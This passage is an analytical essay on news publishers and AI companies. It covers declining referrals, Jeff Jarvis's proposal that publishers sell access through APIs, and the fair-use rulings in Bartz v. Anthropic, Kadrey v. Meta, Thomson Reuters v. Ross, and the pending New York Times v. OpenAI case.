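The available figures support him. Sulzberger cited a study that found AI services refer readers to publishers at a rate 96 per cent lower than Google search. He also cited industry research that found getting a Google user to click a link is ten times harder than it was a decade ago. The white paper *Building Trust in the Open* reports that Google search referrals to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025. AI answers may not account for all of that fall. The same paper reports that referrals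 from Facebook have dropped 80 per cent since 2020, for other reasons.

Jarvis argued in Oregon that a fair market would count what each side contributes, and he used an estimate that a visit is worth 5 to 7 cents to a news site. A hundred visits from search are then worth $5 to $7. If an AI service sends four visits instead, the publisher gets 20 to 28 cents' worth. Jarvis's own method therefore gives publishers a much better claim to payment for AI answers than they had for links. It does little to settle whether they should be paid for training, which sends them no readers but does not necessarily take any away.

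Publishers also have less freedom to refuse than Meta had in Canada. Condé Nast had blocked Google's separate crawler for AI training, but Lynch said its articles, even paywalled ones, could still appear in AI answers. He said the company could have opted out of those answers only by leaving Google's search results too.

### "APIs for news"

In his December 2025 essay, Jarvis argues that publishers should join AI services on terms they help to set. His first argument is that journalists have a moral obligation to provide reliable news through AI, because more people will look for information there whether journalists like it or not. If publishers block AI crawlers, he argues, marketers and propagandists will supply that information instead.

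The study he cites compared the requests in sites' robots.txt files and found far more blocking by reputable sites than by misinformation sites. That is evidence about access, and by itself it cannot show that chatbots give worse answers as a result. Another study in the same essay offers some reassurance, since it found that ChatGPT strongly favoured authoritative third-party sources over companies' own pages and social media. Blocking is also less effective than the files suggest. Sulzberger cited research that about 30 per cent of visits by AI crawlers violate a site's explicit restrictions.

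Jarvis warns that publishers that block AI crawlers will become invisible. He cites Rich Skrenta, the head of Common Crawl, who says models will not search for, quote or link to news brands that shut crawlers out. Skrenta has an interest in open access, but his claim is plausible. A model with no trace of the Courier in its training data may not search there when someone asks about Millbrook. However, publishers seem to lose little right away by blocking crawlers if AI services send them so few readers. Sulzberger would rather have publishers build direct relationships with readers than depend on another intermediary.

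Jarvis claims that "AI no longer needs news". He says the major models have finished their training, and developers will train future ones on synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, or on experience of the physical world. He may be right that old articles are losing value as training text, but a model cannot learn from synthetic data whether a town's mayor resigned this morning. It has to retrieve that news, and companies are still paying for material to retrieve. Digiday reported that the Associated Press has digitised its archive and sells businesses access to it for their AI systems. Jarvis's own proposal also depends on AI companies still needing some news.

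That proposal is an API, a defined channel through which one program requests data from another. Twipe's *A Curated List* (2025) quotes the essential passage, in which Jarvis suggests that news organisations create "keys" for AI companies and use them to open talks about content, branding, links and "possibly payment". At the Courier, it could work like this:

1. An AI company agrees to the paper's terms and receives a key, a code that identifies it.
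2. When a user asks about the mayor, the chatbot sends a request with the key.
3. The Courier's server returns the latest report, with rules on how much to quote and how to credit and link to the paper.
4. The server records the request, so the Courier can charge for it or withdraw the key if the company breaks the rules.

Jarvis leaves the price and the details open. His idea fits his view of copyright, because the AI company would pay for convenient, current access, and both sides could still disagree about fair use. Madhav Chinnappa, who advocates collective deals with AI companies, made a similar case in March 2026 for selling "access, not copyright", according to WAN-IFRA (2026), the world association of news publishers.

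An API earns little if the same report is free on the Courier's website. An AI company will pay for a key only if the API offers something better than the page, such as speed or a searchable archive, or if the paper keeps out crawlers that have no key. Keeping them out is a form of the blocking Jarvis criticises, although a company could end it by accepting the terms.

NPR, the Times and the Guardian opened APIs to outside developers around 2008, and by 2009 Jarvis was calling APIs "the future of content distribution" (Nieman Lab, 2009). The Guardian planned to place its own advertising beside stories that other companies reused. Nieman Reports' *What APIs Can Do for News* found that all three organisations valued their APIs for internal work but had less success with outsiders than they had hoped. Chatbots could create the demand that was missing then, since they request text automatically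 and in great volume.

The Courier would still struggle to build an API and negotiate with every AI company alone. Jarvis has suggested a shared API, and the Reuters Institute describes several initiatives in which publishers already negotiate as groups. A common price could raise the antitrust problem again. Jarvis called the federal bill that would have exempted publishers "legislated blackmail", mainly because it would have forced platforms to negotiate. Under his plan an AI company could decline, and Chinnappa warned that news is already a low priority for the platforms because it brings them little revenue.

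## What the courts have said, and New York Times v. OpenAI

In his December 2025 essay, Jarvis wrote that training a model is "fair use and transformative". He accepted that the courts would need time to settle the question, but he thought a June ruling on the AI company Anthropic had already made the publishers' fight over training "a tenuous strategy".

The Anthropic ruling supports him on training. But two days later, another judge in the same federal district disagreed with much of its reasoning. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against a company that had trained AI on a competitor's text. None of these decisions concerned news, and none binds the New York judge hearing the Times's case against OpenAI.

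### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, including the Books3 collection, where Jarvis found his own. It had also bought and scanned printed books. It kept the pirated and scanned books in a permanent digital library and copied books from it for training. Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copying separately.

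Judge Alsup held that the training copies were fair use. He reasoned that the models learned from the books to write something different, and that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users any infringing text. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes him calling the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". He held that scanning the purchased books was fair use too. Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) explains that Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with more convenient digital ones.

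Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again, and he found no justification beyond its "pocketbook and convenience". He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it, but he did not have to decide that question.

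Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. This is the most useful part of the ruling for Jarvis, because lost licence fees are central to the publishers' case.

### The settlement and the price of one copy

The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. American law lets a jury award between $750 and $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringed. The case eventually covered 482,000 books, so the damages could have been between $361 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

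A judge gave the Anthropic settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the official settlement website. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported that two law firms have appealed, but only over their exclusion from the lawyers' fees. Because the parties settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training.

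Jarvis wrote that if Anthropic had bought one copy of each pirated title, the court would not have found it liable, and each author would have earned the royalty on a single book. This is true only if Anthropic had bought the books instead of pirating them. Alsup approved both the scanning and the training, but he wrote that Anthropic's later purchase of some of the books it had pirated "will not absolve it of liability for the theft", though it might reduce the damages.

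In a News/Media Alliance statement, Danielle Coffey saw the settlement as a sign of "growing recognition that content creators must be compensated". But Anthropic paid for pirating books, and the same judge had ruled that training on them required no payment.

The one-copy remedy is also hard to apply to news. The nearest equivalent at the Millbrook Courier is a subscription, whose terms can forbid subscribers to copy the archive by machine. Paywalls have also become an issue in the Times case, according to *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). If OpenAI got around them, the Times can compare that to Anthropic's piracy.

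### Kadrey v. Meta and the comparison with human learning

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Judge Vincent Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. He agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative but thought market harm mattered more, and he considered three kinds of it.

The first was that Llama might repeat the books, but it could not produce more than about fifty words from any of them, even when the authors' expert tried to make it. The second was that the authors had lost licence fees. Chhabria found that argument circular, because Meta would owe the fees only if training were not fair use. Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs*, a law firm's comparison of the rulings, notes that both judges rejected the argument about fees.

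The third kind, market dilution, is harm from large numbers of competing works that don't copy the originals. If fifty gardening guides share 100,000 buyers a year, each sells 2,000 copies on average. If people then use AI to produce another 950 guides, average sales fall to 100, even if none of the new guides repeats a sentence from the old ones. Chhabria thought this argument could win, but the authors had barely raised it and had offered no useful evidence of lost sales, so he ruled for Meta on the evidence before him. In better-prepared cases, he wrote, "it seems like the plaintiffs will often win".

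*Book authors made the wrong arguments in Meta AI training case* reported that Chhabria also suggested news organisations might have an even stronger case than authors, because a chatbot's answers could compete with their websites. Jarvis did not discuss this when he called the publishers' strategy tenuous, and the ruling is the better guide to how they might win.

The judges disagreed most sharply about Jarvis's comparison of training to reading. The authors suing Anthropic argued that training a model was like using their books to teach a person to write, and that they could forbid it. Alsup replied that everyone reads and then writes. He said people may have to pay to get a book, but charging them each time they remembered it or drew on it would be "unthinkable". He compared the dilution argument to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce too many competing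 works.

Chhabria answered that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, makes the same objection about speed and scale in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*.

The two judges were partly answering different questions. Alsup's comparison is mainly about why a company copies books, while Chhabria's objection is mainly about what happens to the market afterwards.

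### The Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office had rejected the comparison about six weeks before either ruling. In the May 2025 report that followed its inquiry, it pointed out that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training starts from exact copies. It added that fair use doesn't excuse everything people do to learn, and that a student, for example, may not copy every book in a library for her own education. This is a good answer to Jarvis because it holds human learners to the same rule that publishers want for machines.

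The Office accepted that some training could be fair use. It thought training for research was more likely to qualify than training for commercial products that compete with the originals, especially if the developer of those products used pirated copies. It accepted dilution as a form of harm, along with lost licence fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It also thought retrieval was less likely to be transformative when a service summarises news articles instead of linking to them.

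Critics concentrated on dilution, for which the Office had no direct precedent. The Office called this "uncharted territory", and Alsup soon refused to follow it. The law professor Matthew Sag later made the same criticism in the OpenAI litigation, arguing in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that copyright gives rights to individual owners and is a poor fit for speculative harm to authors as a group. The report's standing was also uncertain. The Office released it as a "pre-publication version", and President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. Judges may consult the report but do not have to follow it.

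### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled for the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters. The company owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in court opinions. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine. A Ross contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. The contractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions.

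In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Philadelphia, upheld a decision that copying 2,243 of the headnotes was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a similar purpose, meant to compete directly with Westlaw, and advertised against it by name.

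The two sides drew opposite lessons from the decision. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, which supports fair use, criticised the court's handling of merger. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) wrote for the Copyright Alliance that companies behind chatbots should take the decision as a warning.

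AI companies can fairly reply that Ross's system was not generative. It only found passages in existing court opinions, and Alsup had already distinguished the lower court's decision for that reason. But nobody owns those opinions, and Ross never showed users the headnotes. Ross lost over copying for training alone, because the resulting product competed with the original. Jarvis's separation of training from output does not protect a company in that position.

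### New York Times v. OpenAI

The Times alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed its copyright in two ways, first by copying millions of articles to train models and then by giving users answers that repeat or closely summarise its work. The complaint included examples of a model reproducing long passages nearly word for word. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times manipulated its prompts to get these examples. The Times also accuses the companies of trying to "free-ride" on its investment in journalism by building substitutes for it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). The Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting and other news organisations have brought similar claims, which the same court is hearing together.

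Jarvis objects to the complaint's history of news copyright, but this will hardly affect the outcome of the case, since current law protects the Times's articles. He would also judge training separately from any AI answer that repeats an article. He thinks suing, like blocking crawlers, keeps publishers from reaching people through AI.

On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on questions where the important facts are undisputed. OpenAI relied on the two California decisions and argued that its products do not replace the Times. The Times answered that the authors in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their books, as Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reported. It also argued that Stein should follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the appeals court above him, rather than two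 California trial judges.

Both sides can cite Second Circuit precedent. In 2015 the court approved Google's scanning of millions of books to make them searchable, which helps OpenAI. In 1994 it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied articles from scientific journals, and it counted lost licence fees as harm because publishers had a workable way to sell licences. The news organisations can therefore cite their deals with AI companies as proof that a licensing market exists. Sag replies that a licence bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, does not prove that there is a wider market. Jarvis's claim that AI companies are paying for publishers' silence would, if correct, support Sag's argument.

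OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers count 10.8 million copied articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports both figures. They do not conflict, because the first measures output and the second measures training. OpenAI's figure, about one reproduction per 830,000 conversations, is good evidence that users rarely get an article word for word, but it does not count paraphrases that serve a reader just as well.

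Three days before the motions, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. Its lawyers wrote that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" and that a ruling for the Times would hold back science and the economy. The United States (2026) also pointed out that publications, including the Times, use language models in their own work. The Times accused the administration of siding with "trillion-dollar AI companies" against the people whose work they had taken. Stein does not have to follow the department's view, which is far more favourable to AI companies than the Copyright Office's had been.

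Stein had not ruled by late November 2026. On 4 December the Second Circuit revived a related suit by the news site Raw Story, which accuses OpenAI of stripping titles and authors' names from articles it used for training. Raw Story (2026) called this a major victory, but the court decided only that the publisher may amend its complaint and pursue the claim, and did not consider fair use. The suit is still relevant to Jarvis because it concerns credit, which he thinks journalists should have.

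### Why news may differ from novels

People often read a news story for its facts, while a novel's value lies mostly in how the author tells the story. News therefore has weaker copyright protection than a novel, although a chatbot can replace it more easily. Someone who wants to know whether Millbrook's mayor has resigned may need only one sentence, but few people would accept a summary in place of a novel they wanted to read.

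If the chatbot answers in its own words that the mayor resigned on Tuesday, the Courier loses a visit but probably has no copyright claim over the answer. If the answer follows the Courier's report paragraph by paragraph and keeps its best phrases, it also copies some of the reporter's expression, and a judge can count the lost visit as market harm. The Times also claimed misappropriation, which descends from the hot news doctrine and might have covered the facts themselves, but Stein dismissed that claim in 2025.

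This makes the companies' internal messages less decisive than they look. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and posed an "existential threat" to publishers. Microsoft recorded click-through rates to the Times and the Daily News that were 83 to 93 per cent lower in its Copilot chatbot than in Bing search. Davies and Guaglione reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that chatbots had replaced some visits to the underlying source.

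The defendants' own evidence strongly supports the claim that AI answers replace visits, but it does not show how much of the loss comes from copied expression and how much from facts that anyone may repeat. Sag, who supports OpenAI on training, accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as harm in some circumstances. The Times can also argue, as Thomson Reuters did, that the companies copied its articles to build a competitor, regardless of how the competitor words its answers.

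In a brief supporting neither party, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, agreed that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. A ruling by Stein along those lines would largely support Jarvis's position on training, but would still give publishers a claim to payment for the use that draws readers away from them.
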